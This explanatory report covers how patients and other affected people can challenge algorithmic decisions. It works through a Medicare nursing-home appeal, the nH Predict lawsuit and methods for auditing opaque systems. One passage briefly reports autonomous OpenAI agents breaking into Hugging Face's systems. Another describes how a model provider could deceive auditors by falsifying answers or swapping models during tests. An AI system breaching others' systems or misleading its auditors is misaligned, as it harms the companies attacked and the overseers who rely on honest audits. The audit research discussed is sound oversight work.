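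The request to the plan can be short:

- the detailed explanation and every document the plan sends to the appeal reviewer;
- the latest assessment, with its date, its author and the records that person read;
- any internal coverage criteria the plan applied;
- the name, profession and specialty of the person who decided to end coverage;
- any report that predicted her length of stay, and the facts about her on which the prediction relied.

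A missing prediction report shouldn't delay the appeal. The report could help if it contains a wrong fact or if the insurer's explanation repeats a date from it, but the reviewer still has to decide whether the patient needs the care.

Under federal claims rules, people with private insurance through an employer can also get free copies of everything relevant to their claim. This includes material that the plan considered or generated while making the decision, even if the plan didn't rely on it. A prediction about the patient seems to fit that description, although an insurer might argue that it used the prediction only for planning. The plan must also identify any medical expert it consulted.

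The reviewer's name matters because insurers often divide the work. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) says that care coordinators at naviHealth, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not refuse it. They pass doubtful cases to medical directors, who are physicians. If Holt's plan works this way and a coordinator signed her letter, her lawyer should ask which physician made the decision.

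### What the treating clinician should write

The doctor or physiotherapist should answer the coverage rule point by point and use recent observations. A letter saying that Holt "would benefit from more time" leaves the reviewer to guess why. Her physiotherapist might write:

> On day 13, Mrs Holt could not move from her bed to the toilet without another person supporting her. I treat her five days a week to restore this movement and her ability to walk with a frame. The work needs a physiotherapist because she can put only limited weight on the repaired hip, and I adjust the exercises as it heals. She lives alone, and the home therapy service can visit only twice a week. I will reassess her on day 20.

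The treating doctor should confirm the plan and attach the daily therapy and nursing records. If one record shows that Holt walked ten metres unaided, the doctor should explain that entry, because the insurer will probably find it. The explanation may be that she managed it once, in the morning, with two staff beside her.

Neither clinician has to explain why the model predicted 14 days. If they spend half the letter criticising the algorithm, they may leave out the fact about home therapy that decides the appeal.

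Patients and doctors can also use AI to draft appeals, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) by KFF, a US health policy research organisation. The AI can combine the medical record, plan documents and clinical guidelines, but someone should check every fact and rule in the draft. Holt should also find out what happens to the records she uploads, because federal health privacy law generally doesn't cover technology companies that receive records from patients.

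### Where the appeal goes

Holt's fast appeal goes to a reviewer outside the insurance company. If she loses, she can appeal further. The Code of Federal Regulations lists the levels of Medicare Advantage appeal, which include an independent review body, an administrative law judge, the Medicare Appeals Council and finally a court. Each decision letter should give the deadline for the next appeal.

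A patient with private insurance usually appeals to the plan first. If the plan still refuses, an independent organisation may review the case, and the insurer has to accept its decision. The patient should send the external reviewer all the evidence again, along with anything that answers the plan's latest reasons for refusing.

Federal rules restrict external review to refusals based on medical necessity, according to *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, a 2026 report from the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation. One study it cites found that these made up only 5% of all refusals. Most of the others were made for administrative or unspecified reasons, or because the plan excluded the service.

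The wording of a refusal could decide whether anyone outside the insurer will look at the case. If the insurer writes "service not covered" when it means that the patient doesn't need the service, the patient should ask it to state which clinical judgement it made.

### Which rules apply to insurers' AI

Congress had passed no significant law on AI in health care by late May 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Patients therefore depend on general appeal rights, rules for particular programmes and state laws. Their type of insurance determines which of these they can use.

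| Type of insurance | Main rule on how the insurer decides |
|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | The plan must consider the patient's individual circumstances, and a health professional must review refusals based on medical necessity |
| Medicaid managed care (public insurance mainly for people on low incomes) | A person with suitable expertise must decide to refuse care. States can add AI requirements to their contracts with plans |
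| Health plan that an employer funds itself | The plan must give claims a "full and fair" review. Federal guidance has not said what this means for AI, and state AI laws probably do not apply |
| Private insurance that a state regulates | Federal appeal rights apply, plus the state's AI law if it has one |

Most workers with insurance through an employer are in plans that the employer funds itself, and even a strong state AI law may give them no protection. Holt probably couldn't rely on one either, because federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage.

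Only nine states had laws specifically about AI in coverage decisions as of April 2026, according to Digital Health Insights, which cites KFF. At least 25 had issued guidance based on a model bulletin from the national association of insurance regulators. KFF gives examples of what the state laws require, and a person appealing could use each one to ask a different question.

| State | Requirement | How a patient could use it |
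|---|---|---|
| Utah | The insurer must disclose its use of AI to the public, the regulator, its network of providers and each enrollee | Ask whether the system played a part in this decision |
| California | A qualified practitioner must review decisions on medical necessity, and the insurer must periodically check the AI tool's accuracy | Ask who reviewed the case and what that person read |
| Illinois | Only a "clinical peer" may refuse care as medically unnecessary, and an algorithm may not decide alone | Ask for the reviewer's profession and specialty |
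| Alabama | AI decisions on prior authorization must reflect the patient's clinical history and circumstances | Point to a fact in the chart that the decision ignored |
| Texas | The insurance commissioner may inspect an automated system at any time | Ask the regulator to examine material the patient cannot get |

Of these laws, KFF cites only Utah's as requiring insurers to tell every enrollee about their use of AI. That general notice may not show whether the insurer used AI on a particular request. California's requirement comes from SB 1120, enacted in September 2024. Holland & Knight summarises the law as ensuring that automated systems don't make these decisions alone. Under the law, insurers must also describe their use of AI in written policies that patients can request, but they don't have to mention AI in the refusal letter.

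Requiring a human to make the decision helps only to the extent that the person reviews the claim properly. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused claims in batches without opening the patients' files, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the process sped up payment for routine tests that patients had already received. The computer program ProPublica described flagged mismatches between tests and diagnoses, which doesn't require AI.

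In a similar federal case, the Department of Labor alleged that a large claims administrator had automatically refused claims in bulk without considering whether each patient needed the service. The case ended in a settlement that created a fund to compensate patients. A human signature would not have answered the department's objection unless somebody had also examined each claim, so patients should ask who reviewed their claim and what that person read.

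Traditional Medicare has also begun to use AI in these decisions through its WISeR pilot, which started on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies help decide in advance whether to approve selected services, including skin substitutes for wounds, some treatments for orthopaedic pain and implants that stimulate nerves. The pilot doesn't cover nursing-home stays like Holt's. According to KFF, attempts to obtain information about the pilot's AI tools have already led to litigation.

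State protections may also shrink. The Trump administration wants Congress to override state AI laws it considers burdensome, and a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order cannot override a state law by itself. An appeal should rest mainly on the plan's coverage rule, which would still apply if a state AI law were overridden.

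### How often people are refused, appeal and win

The best figures concern *prior authorization*, in which a patient needs the insurer's approval before receiving care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) uses official Medicare data. The Commonwealth Fund surveyed adults aged 19 to 64 between July and October 2025, including 4,589 with private insurance.

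| | Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Traditional Medicare, fiscal year 2022 | Private insurance, 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 7.7% of requests, fully or partly | 27.6% of requests | 21% of adults said they or a family member had a refusal in the past year |
| Appealed | 11.5% of refusals | 6.4% of refusals | About half of those with a refusal |
| Successful | 80.7% of appeals, fully or partly | 28.7% of first-level appeals | 30% got the recommended care approved; 33% got a bill reduced or removed |

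The columns aren't directly comparable because the Medicare figures count requests, while the survey counts people, who may remember a serious refusal better than a minor one. Traditional Medicare's higher refusal rate doesn't show that it is stricter overall, because it requires prior authorization for far fewer services, chosen partly over concerns about unnecessary use. Traditional Medicare refused 22.9% of requests in fiscal year 2024, but comparable appeal figures aren't available for that year.

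In the private insurance results, the 30% applies to people who challenged a refusal before treatment. Another quarter of them got approval for different care, and a third were refused again. The 33% applies to people who challenged an unpaid claim after treatment.

For every 100 Medicare Advantage refusals, patients or their doctors appealed between 11 and 12 and won about 9. Nobody knows how many of the other 88 or so would have been overturned on appeal. Holt's chance of winning may differ from the 80.7% success rate, because appealed cases may differ from the rest, and some succeed only because a doctor supplies a missing document. The data also don't separate nursing-home care from other services or show which decisions involved AI.

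Refusal rates and appeal outcomes vary widely between insurers. UnitedHealth Group refused 12.8% of requests and Elevance Health 4.2%, but Elevance received three times as many requests per member. A patient choosing a plan would therefore need to consider how often the insurer requires approval as well as how often it refuses. Appeals succeeded in 51.0% of cases at Kaiser and 95.5% at Centene.

Many people surveyed by the Commonwealth Fund didn't appeal because they thought it would make no difference, doubted that they had the right, or didn't know whom to contact. A refusal letter with a named contact, a clear deadline and a list of useful evidence would help more than a better explanation of an algorithm, which would solve none of these problems. Consumer assistance programmes, which still exist in 31 states and the District of Columbia, can also help people appeal.

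Delay can harm patients even when their appeal succeeds. Among people refused care in advance, 41% said the refusal delayed treatment and 28% said a health problem got worse. Nearly 80% of those who had received an appeal decision waited at least two weeks for it. Patients whose health could suffer during the wait should ask for an expedited appeal and have their doctor explain the danger.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

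The algorithm that predicted Frances Walter's 16.6-day stay is called nH Predict. In November 2023, patients and families sued UnitedHealth Group and its subsidiary naviHealth, alleging that the companies used nH Predict in place of physicians to refuse care. One of the patients was Gene Lokken, who entered hospital in May 2022. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that his medical records show a fractured leg and ankle, that appeals were filed for him, and that his plan didn't cover his care after the refusal, but it denies the main allegations.

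In February 2025, the court dismissed most of the lawsuit's claims because federal Medicare law overrode them. The remaining claims concern the company's promise in the insurance contract that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The plaintiffs have to show that the company broke this promise, which is a narrower question than whether Lokken needed more care.

UnitedHealth Group says that only physician medical directors refuse care, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. The company says the tool estimates how long similar patients stayed, how much function a patient may regain and what help she may need at home. It says care coordinators use these estimates to plan her discharge and to help choose dates for checking whether she still qualifies for coverage, though they set the final dates themselves.

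Even if this account is accurate and the physician personally makes every decision, a short prediction could raise a patient's chance of losing coverage by leading to earlier and more frequent reviews. If each review had a 5% chance of wrongly ending her care, four independent reviews would carry a risk of about 19%.

The plaintiffs asked for documents in seven categories during discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side has to give the other relevant evidence. On 9 March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota granted much of the request in its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*.

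| Subject | What the court ordered the companies to provide | What it refused |
|---|---|---|
| Handling of claims | Policies and training for nursing-home claims since 2017, and documents discussing nH Predict | Documents about facilities where the companies do not use the tool, and about general medical standards |
| Design of the tool | How it works, its goals, whether its makers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, and who developed it | Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
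| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle these claims, and on projected savings | General figures for company value, revenue and profit |
| Investigations | Government investigations of AI in these claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms or AI tools |
| Staff incentives | Evaluation, pay and discipline documents for care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on these claims | Disciplinary records for every naviHealth employee |
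| Oversight | The AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict and its members' names | Nothing |
| People involved | Contact details for staff involved in notices to 300 potential class members, and the names of those who trained staff to use the tool | Contact details for the staff in all the other cases, who number in the thousands |

The order settles only which evidence is relevant. The judge expressly left open whether the company uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions. The order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this type of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and the tool in 2019. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the algorithm caused the refusals, because the company could have changed its policies or staff incentives at the same time.

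The documents on incentives may be the most revealing. STAT's reporters described a target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days, which is hard to reconcile with using the tool only for planning. Training slides and staff evaluations, unlike the source code, could show whether that target existed and how managers enforced it.

The court's refusal to order disclosure of the source code reflects the claims that remain. Those claims concern whether physicians made the decisions, which depends mainly on what people did. If the plaintiffs had claimed that the model discriminated against disabled patients, its data and rules would have been much more relevant.

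UnitedHealth originally had 21 days to hand over the documents. The judge later gave it until 29 April (Hilton, 2026, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*). *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) schedules the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, more than four years after it began. The court hadn't certified the case as a class action when UnitedHealth filed its latest answer in September 2026.

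Holt can't wait for that trial, and a win there wouldn't necessarily give her what she needs. The plaintiffs argue, among other things, that members overpaid for insurance because they didn't get the review they were promised. Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs want the company's pricing bids to Medicare to calculate this loss. Those bids wouldn't help a reviewer decide whether Holt can go home on day 15.

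### What lawyers need that patients do not

In *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Systems*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) examined 31 US entries from databases of lawsuits and reported harms involving AI in health care. Twelve entries concerned legal cases and 19 concerned other reports of harm. Some entries described the same case because the researchers kept duplicates from different databases.

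Eleven of the 12 legal entries concerned systems that affected clinical decisions. In all 11, someone other than a physician had used the system, usually an insurer or state agency. None of the cases was a malpractice claim, although physicians have expressed concern about their liability when they use AI.

The pattern doesn't show that doctors' AI tools are safe. Mansi and Riedl suggest that patients may not know when a doctor has used AI, that relatively few doctors used it for clinical decisions at the time, and that hospitals may withdraw bad tools before anyone sues. They also selected their entries from particular databases and don't claim a complete count. But the pattern supports giving more attention to patients' representatives, since most research on explanations in medicine has focused on doctors.

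A lawyer challenging a system has to connect one patient's experience with the way an organisation works. For Holt's appeal, it is enough to show that she needed daily skilled care on day 15. For a class action, her lawyer would also need evidence on these questions:

- **Other patients.** Did the same thing happen to many people, and can the lawyer identify them?
- **Responsibility.** Who designed the system, who bought it, who set the staff targets and who could override it?
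- **Cause.** Would the insurer have refused the care anyway?
- **Combined effects.** Did an error in a doctor's AI-drafted note enter the insurer's system and affect its prediction?
- **Loss.** What did the refusal cost the patients, and how can an expert calculate it?

Lawyers know how to question a doctor about a decision but may have less experience with algorithms. Mansi and Riedl therefore propose explanation tools that show legal representatives both the technical and the human parts of a decision. They haven't tested such a tool. The tool would depend on records the insurer holds, so using it may first require a court order.

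Some of the state cases moved faster. Judges ordered states to stop using systems that cut people's benefits and to restore the earlier method of allocating care. Mansi and Riedl found that private companies tended to use their systems for longer, often until patients brought class actions. A lawyer who asks a court to stop a system may protect people who haven't yet been refused, which an individual appeal can't do.

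Patients who might later join a lawsuit should still appeal on time. One of UnitedHealth's defences in the nH Predict case is that plaintiffs had to complete the appeal process before going to court. Holt should keep the notice, the envelope or email that shows when it arrived, her appeal, and any report that mentions 14 days.

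## How to test a decision system without seeing inside it

Holt can win her appeal without testing the insurer's model, because her reviewer can rely on her chart. For other people, the system's output is most of the evidence against them. A lender may refuse an applicant, or a school district may dismiss a teacher, because of a score. To challenge the decision, they need to find out whether the system got their case right, often when a company won't show them how it works.

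Outsiders can still test such a system. The table lists six methods, starting with the one that needs the least access.

| Method | What it can prove | What it misses | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the input data | A fact on file is wrong | Whether that fact affected the result | The affected person |
| Rerun the case with corrected data | The error changed the result | Facts the system has no field for | The affected person or a reviewer, if the decision maker runs the test |
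| Ask what-if queries | The result depends on a particular detail | Anything the person doesn't think to ask about | The affected person, ideally with a case worker |
| Compare matched cases | The system treats similar people differently | Which of two conflicting decisions is wrong | Regulators, unions, lawyers acting for a group |
| Inspect logs | What the system produced and how often staff overrode it | What staff were thinking, and anything nobody logged | Reviewers, regulators, lawyers with a court order |
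| Give an expert confidential access | How the calculation works and whether it ran correctly | Whatever the terms of access exclude | Court experts and auditors |

### Confirm the data and rerun the case

Confirming the record with the person would have caught the mistake in Aisha's file. Huang and Grote go too far in saying that this guarantees any error will come to light, because people can't confirm a figure they have no way of knowing, such as a score bought from another company. But the method costs little and reveals almost nothing about the model.

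Suppose Holt's file wrongly records that she lives with a daughter and that she walked without a frame before her fall. Before correcting either error, the insurer should rerun the file unchanged. If the prediction isn't 14 days again, the system or the file has changed since the refusal, and the test can't show what caused the original result.

The insurer should then correct each mistake separately and both together. Living alone might raise the prediction from 14 days to 15 and the frame might not change it, but the two together might raise it to 19. The insurer must also update anything it worked out from the wrong facts. If the model also has a field for "help at home", correcting only the field about the daughter will understate the effect.

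If the corrected file still gives 14 days, Holt can still rely on her physiotherapist's note.

### What-if queries on a limited budget

A person can use a what-if query to test a suspicion as well as a correction. Freiesleben and colleagues propose what-if access, in which the person chooses a limited set of relevant inputs and the decision maker reports the model's estimated probability for each.

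Huang and Grote would let people make a limited series of queries to test their own theories about what went wrong. They would also provide a case worker, because people may not know which of their circumstances matter. Kyle Behm, the rejected applicant, might not have realised that his bipolar disorder affected his personality test. Huang and Grote compare the case worker to a doctor who asks a patient with headaches about changes the patient hadn't thought to mention.

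Suppose a lender gives Rosa a score of 52 and approves anyone who scores at least 60. The model uses five yes-or-no traits that should not matter: her sex and whether she is married, has children, was born abroad or receives a disability benefit. There are 31 ways to change one or more of these traits, but the lender allows her only ten queries.

| Query | What Rosa changes | Score |
|---|---|---|
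| 1 | Nothing | 52 |
| 2 | Born in the country | 57 |
| 3 | Married | 56 |
| 4 | Male | 52 |
| 5 | No children | 52 |
| 6 | No disability benefit | 50 |
| 7 | Born in the country and married | 61 |

No single change gets her a loan, but she can use the scores to choose which traits to combine. If the effects are additive, gains of 5 and 4 points should bring her score to 61, and her seventh query returns that score.

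She would have a much harder time if the lender answered only "approve" or "refuse". Her first six queries would all be refused. If the effects always add up, only 4 of the remaining 26 combinations would get her approved, and four random tries would have about a 51% chance of finding one. Changing all five traits at once would also get her refused, with a score of 59, because removing the disability benefit lowers her score.

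Huang and Grote suggest either testing the most plausible theories first or spreading the queries across different kinds of detail. With ten queries, Rosa can do some of both by testing each forbidden trait once and using the scores to choose combinations for the remaining queries. If none of the ten answers revealed a problem, the lender could still be at fault, because most combinations would remain untested.

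Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should mediate when the person and the decision maker have conflicting interests. A case worker employed by the lender would have the same conflict of interest as the lender, so a regulator, a court or a charity would be a better employer.

### Comparing matched cases

Rosa's queries can't show whether the system uses something like her postcode as a stand-in for a forbidden trait. To find out, somebody has to compare many people who are alike in the ways that should matter but differ in that trait. A regulator can do this with real files or by submitting pairs of invented applicants.

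A single pair proves little, because either result could be wrong, and comparing small groups isn't much better. If a lender approves about half its applicants, the difference in approval rates between two groups of 100 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin falls to about 4 points.

For this kind of test, running more cases usually helps more than seeing inside the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small models on artificial data and had an auditing program estimate the gap between two groups' average results. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut its average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, if the program was large enough to use them. Access to the model's internal calculations cut the error by only 1 to 3 points. The gap is a difference between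 outputs, so the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs.

The decision maker can reply that the groups differ in some way the files don't record. The regulator then has to collect the missing information for a sample of cases, or ask the decision maker to prove that the difference matters.

### Reading the logs

An insurer that bought its model from a vendor usually still has records it can disclose, even if it says it has none. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists what an organisation typically holds when it deploys another company's model: logs of the model's use, the prompts in force, the documents the model retrieved and the settings that connected it to other software. The insurer doesn't need the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or its training data to hand over these records.

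Logs can also show how much the staff decided for themselves. Suppose they ended coverage within a day of the predicted date for 190 of 200 patients. Holt's lawyer could argue that recoveries differ from predictions more than this, so the staff must have used the predictions to set the dates. The insurer could answer that the dates match because its model is accurate.

A better test is to look at cases where the chart contradicted the prediction. If 20 patients still couldn't walk when their predicted stay ended, and the staff stopped paying for all of them, the model's general accuracy is a poor explanation for those decisions. If the staff kept paying for 15, Holt's lawyer needs a different argument.

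A log can record that an employee opened a file, but not whether they thought about it. The decision maker also writes and keeps the log. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that no single party sees everything, because outsiders often notice behaviour that doesn't appear in controlled tests. Holt's lawyer should therefore compare the insurer's log with the nursing home's own records of calls and letters.

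### Letting an expert see protected material

Some disputes depend on the calculation itself. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes ways for an outside expert to examine a model without leaking the company's secrets.

- The expert can work through a restricted connection that runs tests on the model but doesn't allow copying. In one version, the expert develops the tests on a mock model and the company's servers run them on the real one.
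- The expert can work on the company's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors into nuclear facilities on this basis.
- The expert can sign a confidentiality agreement backed by professional rules, as financial auditors do.

Casper and colleagues add that auditors may pose less risk to a company's secrets than its own employees do, since AI developers regularly recruit from one another. Courts can also act as the go-between, as the EU's highest court required in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

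The terms of an outside investigation matter as much as access to the system. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could answer only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. A court that appoints an expert should at least let the expert choose the questions and run the system.

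### When limited disclosure fails: the Houston teachers

Teachers in Houston, Texas, could use almost none of these methods. From the 2011–12 school year, the district rated them partly by a "value-added" score, which compared their students' progress on standardised tests with the state average. The software company SAS calculated the scores and kept its method secret. The district used the scores to define which teachers were ineffective, and aimed to keep no more than 15% of those teachers. The teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers, according to Education Week (2017).

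The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas records that each teacher received a general description of the method, a guide to reading their reports, and a list of their students with the share of each student's teaching attributed to that teacher. A teacher could spot a student who didn't belong on the list, but couldn't check the calculation, because each score also depended on the test results of other teachers' students.

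Getting a score recalculated was no easier, because the district told teachers that it couldn't redo one score alone. It would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's score. The district didn't check the scores itself and had no access to the source code. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than a teacher could, but still couldn't reproduce the scores. Even tiny errors could matter, because an index of −2.01 put a teacher in the lowest category and −1.99 did not.

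The judge compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests after their urine samples had been destroyed. The controllers had received a description of the laboratory's general methods, but an appeal court held that they should have been able to test the samples themselves. The judge found that Houston's teachers likewise had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores.

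The judge let only the claim about unfair procedure go to trial and rejected the others, including the claim that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching. The district settled in October 2017 and agreed not to use the evaluation method (American School & University, *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method*).

A general description might have been enough if each score had depended only on a few facts the teacher knew. When a score depends on thousands of other people's results, an independent expert must be able to recalculate it from the original data. Trying to reproduce the score is therefore a good test of whether the expert has had enough access.

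Education Week reported that the method put teachers of high-achieving students and of children learning English at risk of lower scores. Comparing matched cases across many teachers could have confirmed that pattern, but it would not have shown whether SAS had calculated any one score correctly.

### Trade secrets, copying, privacy and gaming

Companies object that tests like these would expose their trade secrets. The Houston judge agreed that the teachers couldn't put SAS out of business by forcing it to publish its method. But he added that a secret doesn't entitle a public employer to violate its employees' rights. He said the remedy was to overturn the policy and leave the secret intact. The judge in the nH Predict case also protected the source code while ordering the insurer to hand over documents about how the tool works.

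Freiesleben and colleagues go further and doubt that a decision maker should automate a decision at all if it can't give people what they need to contest it. This is persuasive when the decision ends a career or a patient's care. For a ten-euro phone contract, a company could instead offer to have a person decide again without the score.

The fear that customers will copy a model by querying it is realistic. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra examine 32 models that predict how patients fare after a stroke. GPT-6 saw only the models' predictions for patients it invented, and it wrote formulas that closely reproduced those predictions (an average R² of 0.976, where 1 is a perfect match). In the median session it ran code only 12 times, but each run could test a large batch of patients.

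A query limit is a good defence against one person copying the system. The median formula had 128 terms, so Rosa's ten answers would be far too few to work it out. But a thousand applicants could pool 10,000 answers. To make copying harder, the lender could require each query to stay close to the applicant's own file, or give exact scores only to the case worker. Rounding the scores would also help, but Rosa might then miss the small effects that led her to the right combination.

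Testing can put other people's privacy at risk in two ways. Matched cases come from real files, so an auditor or court should compare them and report only the result. Queries can also leak information about the people whose data trained the model. Huang and Grote say that technical protections exist but work only if the number of queries is limited. They accept that this limit will stop some people from finding the evidence they need, and would weigh privacy against what is at stake in the decision.

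Gaming is a weaker objection to contesting than to recourse. Huang and Grote acknowledge that people who understand a model can adjust their details to get a better result, and that those who already have advantages are best placed to do so. But Rosa is challenging a past decision, so she has to prove what was true when it was made. She also can't change where she was born, so she can't game the model by learning that it favours people born in the country. Queries about debts or spending are more useful for gaming, so a lender could reasonably limit those to facts she claims are wrong.

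The cost of staff may be the hardest objection to answer. A case worker's time usually costs much more than a query to a working system, and Huang and Grote leave open how much expense is tolerable. A short form that lets people correct their data and request a rerun would settle some cases without a case worker.

### Whether the tested system made the decision

Even a perfect test is useless if the company runs it on a different system from the one it uses to make decisions. Companies update their models, often without telling anyone. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice.

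The simplest protection is a log that records the input, exact output and time of each decision, along with the model's version number and any settings or prompts in force. The company should keep old versions of the model for as long as people can appeal.

The company can also calculate a hash of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one number in the file. This takes almost no effort. If the company gives the code to a regulator when it starts using the model, a reviewer can later confirm that the file is the same one. The hash doesn't show that this file produced Holt's prediction, so the reviewer should also run Holt's original data through the model.

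A single matching decision may be a coincidence. If an old and a new version of a system agree on 90% of yes-or-no decisions, 20 logged cases chosen at random would all match about 12% of the time. Comparing exact scores would reveal a difference with far fewer cases. Language models are harder to check this way because they can write different text from the same prompt, so a reviewer may have to run the case several times to see whether the disputed statement reappears.

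These checks still depend on logs that the company controls, but cryptography can reduce the need to trust the company. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, a company can prove that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the model. Godinot and colleagues say that such methods offer strong guarantees, but usually need the company's active cooperation and may require a lot of extra computing. Secure hardware can confirm which software it is running, but users have to trust the manufacturer. Neither method shows that the input was true or the decision right, and neither can recover a version that nobody recorded at the time.

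Proofs may be more practical for audits of many people. In one method from *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026), the owner runs the model once on a large public sample, and each auditor checks the claimed statistics on far fewer cases. The owner's work grows with 1/g² and each auditor's with 1/g, where g is the size of the discrepancy the auditor wants to detect. Ignoring constant factors, detecting a discrepancy of one percentage point takes roughly 10,000 cases for the owner and 100 for each auditor.

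A company could also keep the right model and give false answers during the test. Godinot and colleagues calculate that in an audit of 400 cases, split equally between two groups, a company can hide a one-point gap by changing two answers. If the auditor already knew the true answers to 20 of the cases, and the company couldn't tell which, the auditor would have about a 10% chance of catching it. They propose making the company answer a much larger set of questions without knowing which ones the auditor will use, so that it has to falsify many more answers. This doesn't help Holt, because the insurer knows which case she is contesting.

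### Whether outside tests are enough for an audit

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only send queries can't audit a system rigorously. Queries can reveal a fault, but the auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and so can't rule one out. A developer that knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the fault. Queries also test the model together with any filters around it, which makes the cause of a fault harder to find. Casper and colleagues want auditors to see the model's weights and internal calculations, along with the training data, documentation and results of the developer's own tests.

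*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* concludes that examiners do better to test decisions directly than to rely on explanations the company chooses itself. It also warns that no explanation method or regulation can fully force a company to use an opaque model in the public interest, so a society unwilling to leave the company any discretion would have to ban such models for that use. The argument supports outside testing as long as the examiner chooses the tests.

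*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit and says it carries less risk than deeper access. It also says the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice, but this is true only if the company answers honestly.

Later experiments support each side on different points. Liu and Yang planted one serious flaw in each of 24 of their stroke models, such as predicting too low a risk for one group of patients. GPT-6 found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts using only queries. A simple program written to look for those kinds of flaw found all 24. For two models, the researchers also gave GPT-6 the weights, but its descriptions of them barely improved.

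But the flaws were large, and the instructions named the three kinds to look for. GPT-6 also reported hundreds of other problems. A program could check some of these reports, and 60% of those failed the test Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but small, but 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers couldn't find in the model. A lawyer who uses such a tool should confirm each alleged flaw with a fresh query, then show that it affected the client.

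Goyal and colleagues found that seeing inside the model matters more when the company may be cheating. They simulated a company that answers some queries with the model's output for a different person. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, no matter how many queries or how much computing power it had. Also giving the auditor the raw score and the model's internal calculations raised its average performance from 0.50 to about 0.69, on a scale where 0.50 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

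The access an auditor needs therefore depends on the claim. Rosa can prove with seven honest answers that she was denied a loan because of her birthplace and marital status, but a company that claims its model never discriminates needs much stronger evidence. If Holt's insurer tells her reviewer that an audit found no problems, the reviewer should ask what the auditor could see, who chose the tests, and whether they included patients who live alone and can't reach the toilet without help.

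## How a reviewer decides a challenge, and whether reviews catch errors

However well outsiders test the insurer's model, a reviewer still has to decide whether Holt's refusal should stand. The reviewer could repeat the mistake of the employee who signed the refusal, by deciding based on the model's prediction of 14 days before reading the physiotherapist's note.

### What the reviewer needs

| What the reviewer needs | In Holt's case | What can happen without it |
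|---|---|---|
| Source material | The nursing home's daily records | The reviewer can judge only whether the refusal letter sounds reasonable |
| The rule | Medicare's conditions for skilled care | Two reviewers decide the same file differently, and nobody can say which is wrong |
| The AI output and its role | The 14-day prediction, the data behind it and what the employee did with it | The reviewer mistakes a prediction for a medical finding |
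| New evidence | The physiotherapist's letter and proof that Holt lives alone | The reviewer decides again on the same incomplete facts |
| Time | Long enough to read the records | The reviewer checks the signature and moves on |
| Power to reverse | Authority to make the insurer pay | The insurer ignores the result |

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that a credible second look requires impartial review, published timelines, access for reviewers, and remedies that fix the rules as well as the outcome. If the insurer's form records everyone's living arrangements wrongly, paying for Holt's care leaves the next patient with the same problem. Abiri is mainly concerned with whether people accept a decision as rightful, and they might do so even if a courteous, impartial review catches few errors.

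A reversal also has to reach the record. Stewart gives the example of a bureau that admits an error but doesn't update its file.

Formal power to override the system may not be enough either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that people who oversee AI need training on cases where the system is known to be wrong, and must be able to override it without harming their careers. A reviewer whose manager counts files closed per day has a reason to agree with the system's output, because a reversal takes longer to write.

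### The order of work

1. Write down the question and the rule. For Holt, the question is whether she needed daily skilled care on day 15 that she could get only in the facility.
2. Read the source material and the new evidence.
3. Record a provisional answer, with reasons.
4. Open the AI output and the first decision, and find out how the output affected that decision.
5. Where they differ from the provisional answer, look for the fact that explains the difference and check it against the source.
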